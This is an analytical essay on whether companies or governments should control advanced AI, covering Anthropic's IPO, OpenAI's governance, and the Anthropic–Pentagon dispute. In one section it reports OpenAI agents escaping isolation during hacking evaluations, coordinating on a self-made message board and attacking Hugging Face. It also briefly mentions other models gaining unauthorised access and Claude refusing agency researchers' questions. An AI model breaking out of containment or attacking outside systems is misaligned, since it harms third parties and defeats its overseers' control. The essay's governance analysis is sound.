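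The sale did benefit outsiders in some ways. The prospectus revealed many details of the company's structure that had been private three weeks earlier, and a listed company must keep publishing its accounts. The sale also added to the money Anthropic has raised, which WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts at more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Microsoft. A company with that much cash has less need to give in to any one investor.

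OpenAI has not yet gone public and does not plan to until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over the board and its committee's contractual rights over releases will survive the public offering.

### Mandate, money and ambition

The simplest objection to executive control is that the people it affects never agreed to it. Customers can cancel a subscription, but models can also harm people who have never used them. Cars and drugs can harm people who don't use them too, yet few people think the executives of the companies that make them need to be elected. Those executives operate within laws that elected governments made and can enforce. The lack of a mandate therefore matters most where laws are weak and executives' decisions have large effects. KSL notes that Anthropic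 itself has said its technology could cure cancer or kill as many as eight billion people, and no elected body decided how much of that risk to accept.

Commercial pressure is easier to document. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. It has enough cash for the first few years, but it can meet the rest only if it grows a great deal. A long pause in releasing better models would put that growth at risk.

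Anthropic has changed its safety policy under competitive pressure. In 2023 it pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The reasoning has some merit. If a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months while the rival carries on, it ends up two months behind. If the rival is less careful, the pause may make the world less safe. But the original pledge was supposed to bind the company even when keeping it hurt the business, and the company could cancel it without anyone else's consent. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will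 slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company presents recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to rivals without it.

Personal ambition is harder to judge, since outsiders can't observe motives. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* were worth between $23 billion and $24 billion each at the first day's closing price, so this is a large sacrifice. But the special share carries votes and no money, and a founder could give away 98 percent of his shares and still have a say in how its votes are used. Worstall's contrast between people who want money and people who want to run others' lives is of little help here, because someone may give up most of a fortune but keep the power in the sincere, perhaps mistaken, belief that he will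 use it well.

### When internal checks met resistance

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board.

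The board had undisputed legal authority, but it depended on employees to keep the company running. In the last section's terms, Altman's winning coalition included the staff and the main investor but not the board. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. People who can refuse orders are a safeguard against a bad leader, but here they weakened the board's oversight of Altman.

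When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, it gave so little explanation that employees and the public could not judge whether the decision was right. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Directors who might have to dismiss a chief executive need evidence they can publish and a way to keep the company running without that person.

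OpenAI's 2025 restructuring was meant to leave its nonprofit with effective control over safety. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. *Not For Private Gain* reconstructs the sequence of events from accounts by OpenAI and others.

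| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents begin exchanging messages on an improvised internal message board |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that they need not stop it |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which the company then repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| Mid-July | About 700 of some 1,200 agents take part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face |
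| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had done this, and realised only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI has software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't using it on these evaluations.

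Nobody planned this attack, so it is not a case of an executive abusing power. But it shows that the power to halt releases may achieve little, because the harm came from a model still being tested. It is also unclear whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. The committee either didn't know about a danger it had authority over, or knew about the warnings and let the evaluations continue.

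Models from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. Each company has a different legal structure, and none of these structures prevented such access.

### Money in elections

Executives can also try to influence the governments that might restrain them. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American elections, mostly to help Donald Trump. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own political groups that year.

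The super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York legislator, had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. Spending against a candidate can deter other legislators even if the candidate wins, because they have to consider whether sponsoring a similar bill is worth facing such a campaign.

AI companies' political money goes to both sides of the debate over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Voters who like those candidates may welcome the gift, but it still gives a company a part in choosing the people who will regulate it.

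So far this spending has not protected the industry from the risk of regulation. Hürriyet Daily News reports that in November investors worried about a crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027 and about growing public hostility to AI. Political money has the most influence on issues that few voters follow. If AI becomes a major election issue, companies may find it harder to shape policy, at least while governments still depend on voters.

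### How worried experts are

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years.

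On average, they gave the centralization of power an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 25 percent), and an 11 percent chance if they took practical and affordable countermeasures. When the whole panel chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 percent included this one, ranking it second, behind weapons and cyberattacks.

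The experts expected countermeasures to reduce the risk from concentrated power less than the risk from reckless competition between developers. With countermeasures, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition fell from about 17 percent to 7 percent. One participant argued that concentrated power is especially hard to reduce because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and can use those benefits to strengthen their position.

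The category covers any group that gains power through AI, including a government, as well as the unfair distribution of benefits, so these numbers are not estimates of the chance that a chief executive seizes power. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy, so two experts who gave the same answer may have imagined very different events.

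The panel may also have been more worried than AI specialists in general. Only a fifth of the experts whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, other participants nominated themselves, and each person rated only the risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. The ranking is therefore more useful than the percentages. The panel ranked concentrated power among the leading risks, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks that get far more attention from safety teams.

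### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the best-known example of a company that came to rule people. It received a royal charter in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. After military victories in Bengal, it acquired the right to collect taxes there in 1765. It kept collecting them during a famine a few years later, in which at least a million people died. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own.

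Parliament was slow to take control of the East India Company. Ministers were able to start regulating the company in 1773, when it needed a government loan, and a government board began to supervise its political decisions in 1784. But the company kept ruling in India until 1858. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and some of its officials came home rich enough to buy seats. The state had also come to depend on the company's revenue and its knowledge of India, as a future government might depend on an AI developer.

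Distance also weakened the company's internal checks. Directors in London waited many months for a reply from Calcutta, and their officials could start a war in that time. AI developers can read messages from their systems instantly, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted over a weekend. Like the directors, a supervisor who checks a week later would find out too late to intervene.

The comparison with the East India Company fails in several ways. The company had a legal monopoly and its own soldiers, while today's AI developers have close rivals and no armies. It ruled people who had no vote in Britain, whereas American developers work within reach of American police and courts, and millions of voters can see what they do. A government could close a data centre far more quickly than eighteenth-century ministers could have recalled an army from Bengal.

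Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian, and their mutiny in 1857 led to the end of its rule. A future company whose AI workforce reliably obeyed its owner would not face that danger. When the East India Company's rule ended, control passed to the British Crown rather than to Indians. People who want to take AI away from companies therefore need to say who would control it instead.

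### What companies have in their favour

Companies employ the people who know how to build and secure advanced AI systems. A government official who took over a laboratory would still rely on its engineers to judge whether a model was safe. Companies also move quickly, although the Hugging Face timeline suggests that they can fail to act on a warning when they do.

Competition probably limits executives more than any trust or committee does. With several developers close together, a chief executive who tries to exploit customers may lose them, and one who threatens a government can't cut it off from frontier AI. But competition also discourages caution, because a company that slows down loses ground to its competitors while everyone shares the safety benefits. A single dominant company could be careful without that risk, but the public would have far less protection if it abused its position.

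Customers leave over quality more readily than over safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because users disliked some of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in the same quarter, and there is no sign that customers punished it for the attack, though one quarter is weak evidence.

Employees can also leave, as a group of OpenAI researchers did in 2021 over fears that the company would not develop AI safely. They founded Anthropic, which gave customers and governments an alternative but also added a competitor, and the people most worried about safety were no longer at OpenAI to object. Staff will have less influence if AI systems take over more of the research.

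Courts offer more dependable scrutiny. Kolter's account of the two delays became public because he had to testify. California's SB 53 can penalise a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. A drawback is that the company writes the rules by which it may later be judged. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 in May 2026. Not For Private Gain describes it as a diluted version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. Under the older document, OpenAI works with outside parties to evaluate models and test safeguards, whereas under the newer one it "may" seek their input.

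AI companies have nevertheless shown some real restraint. Anthropic gives only selected customers access to the version of Mythos with fewer safeguards, and in its dispute with the Pentagon it refused to drop limits on military use of its models. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability, then slowed training while it prepared new safeguards. These decisions caused delays and probably cost money, so a company concerned only with the next quarter's profits would have been reluctant to make them.

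### Restraint that depends on the person in charge

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company was supposed to set out safeguards for a model with critical capabilities before building one. Instead, it classified Astra as critical while the framework was still unfinished, and chose the protections as it went along. Those protections may have been good, but the same executives decided when to pause, what counted as safe enough and when to resume.

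Restraint by company executives is unstable. A new chief executive can reverse it, and so can the current one if a rival catches up or an investor wants faster growth. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in less than two and a half years, under the same leaders who had made it. Founder control can protect a policy from shareholders for much longer, whether the policy is careful or careless.

A good chief executive does not make the arrangement trustworthy, since a bad one may later take the office. Readers who admire Amodei or Altman can test this by imagining the same powers in the hands of the technology executive they trust least. At Meta or xAI, that executive could replace directors who objected. At OpenAI, he would face a committee with real legal powers, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, he would have to win over three other founders and might still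 lose to the trust's directors. The trust gives Anthropic the best protection of the four, though nobody has yet tested it in a serious conflict.

These structures mostly lack an **independent check**, meaning a body that can see what a holder of power does and can block or punish it, and that the holder does not appoint, pay or control. Anthropic's trust is independent but does not follow daily decisions. OpenAI's committee has the right to halt releases but depends on the company for staff and information. The attorneys general of California and Delaware come closest, since voters elect them and OpenAI cannot dismiss them. They can enforce the promises they negotiated, but only if they learn of a breach, and most of what they know about OpenAI's models comes from OpenAI.

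## Control by governments

State attorneys general can already sue AI companies. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, and the company called the suit unfair. The main attraction of public control is that voters can replace an attorney general but not OpenAI's directors. But a government can use its power to punish companies that disagree with it. In August a federal court found that the Trump administration had done this to Anthropic.

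### Incompetent, abusive or captured

People may distrust the government with AI because they think officials lack the skill to oversee it. They may also think officials would use it against their opponents or against citizens in general. Or they may expect AI companies to gain control over the officials meant to oversee them, which political scientists call *regulatory capture*.

Lack of skill, abuse and capture need different remedies. A government that lacks skill needs engineers, better pay for them and access to the models. Courts and legislatures can check abuse, as can laws that limit what even a highly capable official may do. To prevent capture, a government can restrict the jobs officials take before and after public service, publish their meetings with companies, and fund oversight from general taxes.

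The remedies can interfere with one another. Hiring from AI companies is the quickest way to gain skill, but the recruits may hope to return to the industry. A regulator that keeps its distance from companies may lose the people who could spot a misleading test result. More skill also makes an abusive government more dangerous. Advanced AI could do much of the work that clumsy officials can't, so a government's incompetence may not protect people from oppression as some people expect.

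### A contract with two exceptions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with a contract that both sides had accepted. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since left government, described its history in an interview recorded in March 2026 and later published by the Hoover Institution. In the summer of 2024, under President Biden, the Pentagon agreed to use Claude for classified work with several limits, including bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that find, track and kill a target without human oversight. The Trump administration kept both bans when it expanded the arrangement in 2025, in a deal worth up to $200 million. By Ball's account, a new under secretary, Emil Michael, reviewed the contracts that autumn and decided that the Pentagon could not accept them.

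The limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that once Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not read the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The Pentagon had custody of its copies, so Anthropic had to trust it to use them as agreed.

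Michael wanted a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them and the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

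Ball agrees that the law has not caught up. Intelligence agencies don't count bought data as surveillance, and until recently the cost of analysing it limited them to important targets. Suppose an analyst needs two working days to profile one person. Profiling 250 million people would then keep two million analysts busy for a year. If an AI system could do each profile for a dollar, the whole job would cost $250 million. A defence ministry could easily afford that, so people would lose the protection that the cost of analysis had given them, even though the law had not changed.

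A Pentagon spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If that was true, the two bans would have done little to restrict the military. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that the sides might define "surveillance" and "autonomous" differently. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's last offer contained legal language that would let the military ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

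### The punishment

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

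At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. It shut Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems, but other companies could still use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

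The designation rested on two laws, one of which Congress had passed to protect military computer systems from sabotage. Amodei wrote that no administration had applied the label to an American company before. The government's conduct made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. On 2 March Michael signed a memo that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

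Other agencies kept dealing with the company. The court cites news reports that by April the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described an administration that did not fully agree about the company. A government is in practice many offices with different interests, which may restrain an abusive official but also makes it hard for a company to know whose promise to rely on.

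### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The California court ruled almost entirely in the company's favour on 27 August. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. But she found that officials had set out to make a public example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment, and that they had penalised the company without giving it a chance to respond. The government's entire rationale was in Michael's four-page memo. The memo's main argument was that Anthropic might have secret access to models in military use, and the government had largely abandoned it by the time of the ruling.

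The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. It reasoned that one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping judges out of military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

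Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two courts could reach opposite results from the same facts because FASCSA, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the older law does.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
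| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Serious enough to matter | Harmless error |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The D.C. Circuit majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse an order during an operation and that people would die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority relied on. In one, Claude turned down questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic said that a possible operation would break its terms. Both incidents look less serious in the California record. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the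 ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei had also told it that he did not object to the operation. The dissenting D.C. Circuit judge would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

The majority identified a real difference between AI and other military supplies, since a model might refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, even if the developer can no longer access the model. But developers train all leading models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If a tendency to refuse is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate almost any developer. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* likewise interprets the decision as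 giving the government a power it could use against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic won its clearest victory six months after the president's order, but the FASCSA designation is still in force, and military contractors have to remove the company's products when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

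### Whether a company may refuse its government

The argument for the Pentagon starts from how powerful AI may become. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, notes that Amodei himself has compared AI to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is right, Thompson argues, a company that builds advanced AI is building a rival to the American military, which no government will tolerate. Anthropic therefore had to accept a subordinate position or expect the government to try to destroy it. This is the commitment problem again, with the company as the side growing stronger.

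Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, objects on democratic grounds. Even a clause as uncontroversial as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the supplier helps decide, he argues, its executives are making military policy that belongs to elected leaders. One piece of evidence supports his worry. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. An executive who answered such a call during an attack would in effect be part of the chain of command.

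Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks the August ruling underrates the uncertainty commanders face if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

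Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, argues that even if Thompson is right that powerful states will crush anyone who resists, that does not make it acceptable. He adds that the administration did not act as though it had just discovered a private nuclear programme, since it singled out one company instead of regulating the industry, proposed no legislation and offered that company's competitors looser terms. Wiblin concedes to Luckey that difficult contract terms are a fair reason to find another supplier. But he says that Anthropic had no right under the contract to cut the military off suddenly, and that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

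Wiblin also answers a charge of hypocrisy. The investor Marc Andreessen said that people who had spent years demanding government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replies by analogy that someone can support giving a fire chief the power to close streets and still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to reopen them.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, on Astral Codex Ten, puts more weight on the Pentagon's alternatives. It could have cancelled the contract and hired OpenAI or Google, though connecting their models to classified systems would have taken some tedious work. He would even have preferred the Defense Production Act to the blacklist, because forcing unwilling scientists to help with mass surveillance would have looked authoritarian, and he thinks the government should face the political consequences of that. He is less sure that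 contractual bans would have worked. The Pentagon could have signed them and broken them anyway, since a company may be unable to sue over something classified.

Ball sees the punishment as a threat to private property. He says the government is warning every company that it will set out to destroy those that refuse its terms. He adds that foreign customers buy American software partly because they see Microsoft as separate from the state, unlike large Chinese technology companies. He also disputes that "all lawful uses" is a neutral phrase, because in practice the administration decides what is lawful until a court stops it.

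Ball and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Patel opposes both a private and a state monopoly on advanced AI. His position fits the case better than Thompson's choice between a dominant state and a dominant company, because the Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers, so neither side had a monopoly.

Alexander, Wiblin and Judge Lin all accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic. The dispute is over whether the government may also punish a company that won't sell on its terms. Thompson's argument supports laws that cover every developer of very powerful AI, but it is a much weaker justification for blacklisting one developer after a failed negotiation.

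Luckey is right that legislators rather than suppliers should set the limits on military AI, but Congress had not set the limits that Anthropic wanted. A contract was one of the few other ways to set them, but a fragile one. The Pentagon accepted the two bans under one administration, renewed them under the next and rejected them within months, which shows that government commitments can be as short-lived as Anthropic's own pledge to pause.

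OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon makes the Pentagon's objection harder to understand. OpenAI said in July that its military contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. These terms closely resemble what Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI had announced the deal in February, and Ball explained in March that the company was relying on technical safeguards, in the form of a model that could recognise and refuse a request for mass surveillance. Such a safeguard gives a supplier more practical control than a contract clause does. It is also close to the danger that led the D.C. Circuit to let the Pentagon exclude Claude.

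### Who can test a model

Some governments have become good at testing AI. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, has recruited researchers from leading AI companies and tests those companies' models, often before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. Its testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined, but this was getting harder. In tests on biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

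The institute shows that a government can hire people who understand frontier models and can find faults that developers have missed. But it has no power to act on what it finds. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it can't delay a release. Its lack of power may help it recruit and win companies' cooperation, because a developer has less to fear from showing a model to an adviser than to a regulator. However, a company could stop cooperating just when the results began to threaten its plans.

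The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also depends on cooperation from developers. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity, the NSA now also runs voluntary tests. The NSA has great expertise in computer security, but it also breaks into foreign networks. If it found that a new model was excellent at discovering flaws in software, it would have reasons both to warn the public and to keep the discovery for itself. A civilian body would have less of a conflict of interest, though it might see less classified information about threats.

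The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at last quarter's level for a year, it would total about $68 billion, and the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

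The fine is large enough to matter even to a company of Anthropic's size, but imposing it takes time. The Commission must first give the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. They replace their flagship models every few months, so few people may still be using a model by the time the Commission finishes a case about it. An order to restrict or withdraw a model may therefore be more effective than a fine, if the Commission is willing to use it against American companies over the US government's objections.

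Testing before release would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. To catch an attack like that, a government would need access to what companies do internally, and few companies will offer that much access unless the law requires it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the US government's newest AI body, whose job so far is to coordinate and advise. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it is also expected to examine how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

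Its leader, Jay Clayton, is a lawyer rather than an AI researcher, but he has run a regulator. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he was its chairman. That experience would be useful if the force were given rules to enforce. For now, its announced purpose is to keep America in the lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who believes this will find it hard to recommend anything that slows American companies.

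The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it could do little to restrain either of them. Its members include Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had announced his own department's boycott of Anthropic in March. Anthropic would have reason to hesitate before telling the force about a security failure, though these appointments don't prove that the force will treat it unfairly.

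Regulatory capture is another concern, because officials and executives who expect to change places may come to see regulation in the same way. Scott Kupor, another member, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The firm is a backer of the political group Leading the Future. People also move from government to industry. Caroline Zier, who heads OpenAI's national security initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to a secretary of defense. Both bring knowledge that their new employers need, and neither career is evidence of misconduct.

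### What the public trusts

Surveys find no strong preference for governments over companies. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. About 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government, and 59 percent had little or none in companies. AI experts were not much more confident in either. Pew surveyed the public in August 2024, so the answers do not reflect the present administration or the events of 2026.

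In a later Pew survey, from spring 2025, 44 percent of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Across the 25 countries surveyed, trust ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. These answers probably reflect what people think of their government in general more than what they know about its AI policy. High trust is also weak evidence that a government deserves it, since people may trust a government that hides its failures.

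Wiblin cites a poll by YouGov and The Economist on the issue raised by the Anthropic dispute. Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use of their products as to say the military should use them however it wants. This weakens the claim that a company defies the public whenever it refuses an elected government, though it doesn't mean that Americans want executives to run the armed forces.

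### Too strong or too weak

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that advanced AI could leave governments with too much power or too little. The paper builds on *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their account, people are free only where the state is strong enough to enforce laws and protect them from one another, and society is strong enough to control the state. A state much stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while a much weaker one is an "absent Leviathan" that leaves people at the mercy of warlords, feuds or rigid custom. Free countries stay in the corridor between the two only while state and society both keep gaining strength.

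Bullock, Hammond and Krier focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They expect it to push countries towards one side of the corridor or the other, and examine its effects at three levels of government.

At the lowest level of government, officials use discretion. A benefits officer may overlook a late form because the applicant was in hospital, or may demand a bribe to overlook it. An AI system could end both the bribery and the leniency. At a higher level, whole agencies could come to consist of connected software that a few people design and nobody fully understands. Decisions would be difficult to appeal, since there might be no official who had made them. At the highest level, citizens tell the government what they want through elections, consultations and protests. AI could help officials understand millions of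 comments on a proposed law, but it could also let a few organisations write millions of fake ones.

The state would become despotic if it adopted AI much faster than citizens could learn to monitor it. Cheap surveillance and automatic enforcement would give officials control that no past government could afford. If companies and private groups adopted AI while the state fell behind, the state would become absent, meaning that it would keep its formal powers but lose the ability to use them. For example, if every taxpayer had an AI accountant better than the tax office's, and every company could file a thousand expert lawsuits a week, courts would clog up, revenue would fall, and people might turn to private firms for security and for settling disputes.

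The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows, on a small scale, the dangers of both government and company control. Anthropic feared a state that could watch everyone, and the Pentagon feared depending on a company it couldn't command. Both fears can be reasonable, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. If Congress banned the government from using advanced AI, the state couldn't use it for surveillance but would also be less able to supervise the companies.

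Bullock, Hammond and Krier recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with real human oversight, and rules that regulators can revise quickly. These recommendations are sensible but general. The corridor has no measurable edges, so a legislature can't use the theory to judge whether a particular surveillance contract would take the country out of it. The changes described in *The Narrow Corridor* also took generations, which gave citizens time to form unions, newspapers and parties in response to a stronger state. If AI gives a government new powers within a few years, society may not keep up, especially if citizens are also losing the economic importance that made officials listen to them.

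### Elections, courts and lawful force

Governments still have one obvious advantage over companies, among others, which is that voters can remove them. If an administration misuses AI, its opponents can campaign on the issue and undo the policy if they win, whereas Meta's other shareholders can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg. But elections come only every few years and combine many issues in one choice. A voter who liked an administration's tax policy but disliked its treatment of Anthropic had only one vote to express both opinions.

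Courts examine individual cases and make officials give reasons. The Pentagon had to hand over its records, including the four-page memo, and Anthropic could show the judge the friendly email of 4 March. A company that cut off a customer out of spite would rarely have to explain itself like that. Judge Lin could also rule against the president without losing her job. But judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did, and much of the government's most dangerous use of AI may count as national security. Courts also can't act until someone brings a case, and citizens may never find out that an intelligence agency has secretly analysed their records.

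A third advantage is the state's monopoly on lawful force, meaning only the government, or someone it authorises, may use violence to make others obey. Somebody has to be able to raid a laboratory that is making a biological weapon, or shut down a data centre whose owner ignores a court order. If companies did this, they would need private armies, and disputes between them could turn violent. The monopoly also means that even the largest AI company can't openly defy the law for long.

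A government's monopoly on force makes advanced AI more dangerous in its hands than in a company's. A company that wanted to seize a country would first have to acquire the means of force, while a head of state already commands them and could use AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. So a government's claim to control AI is strongest where other bodies can restrain it, and weakens as the government becomes able to ignore them.

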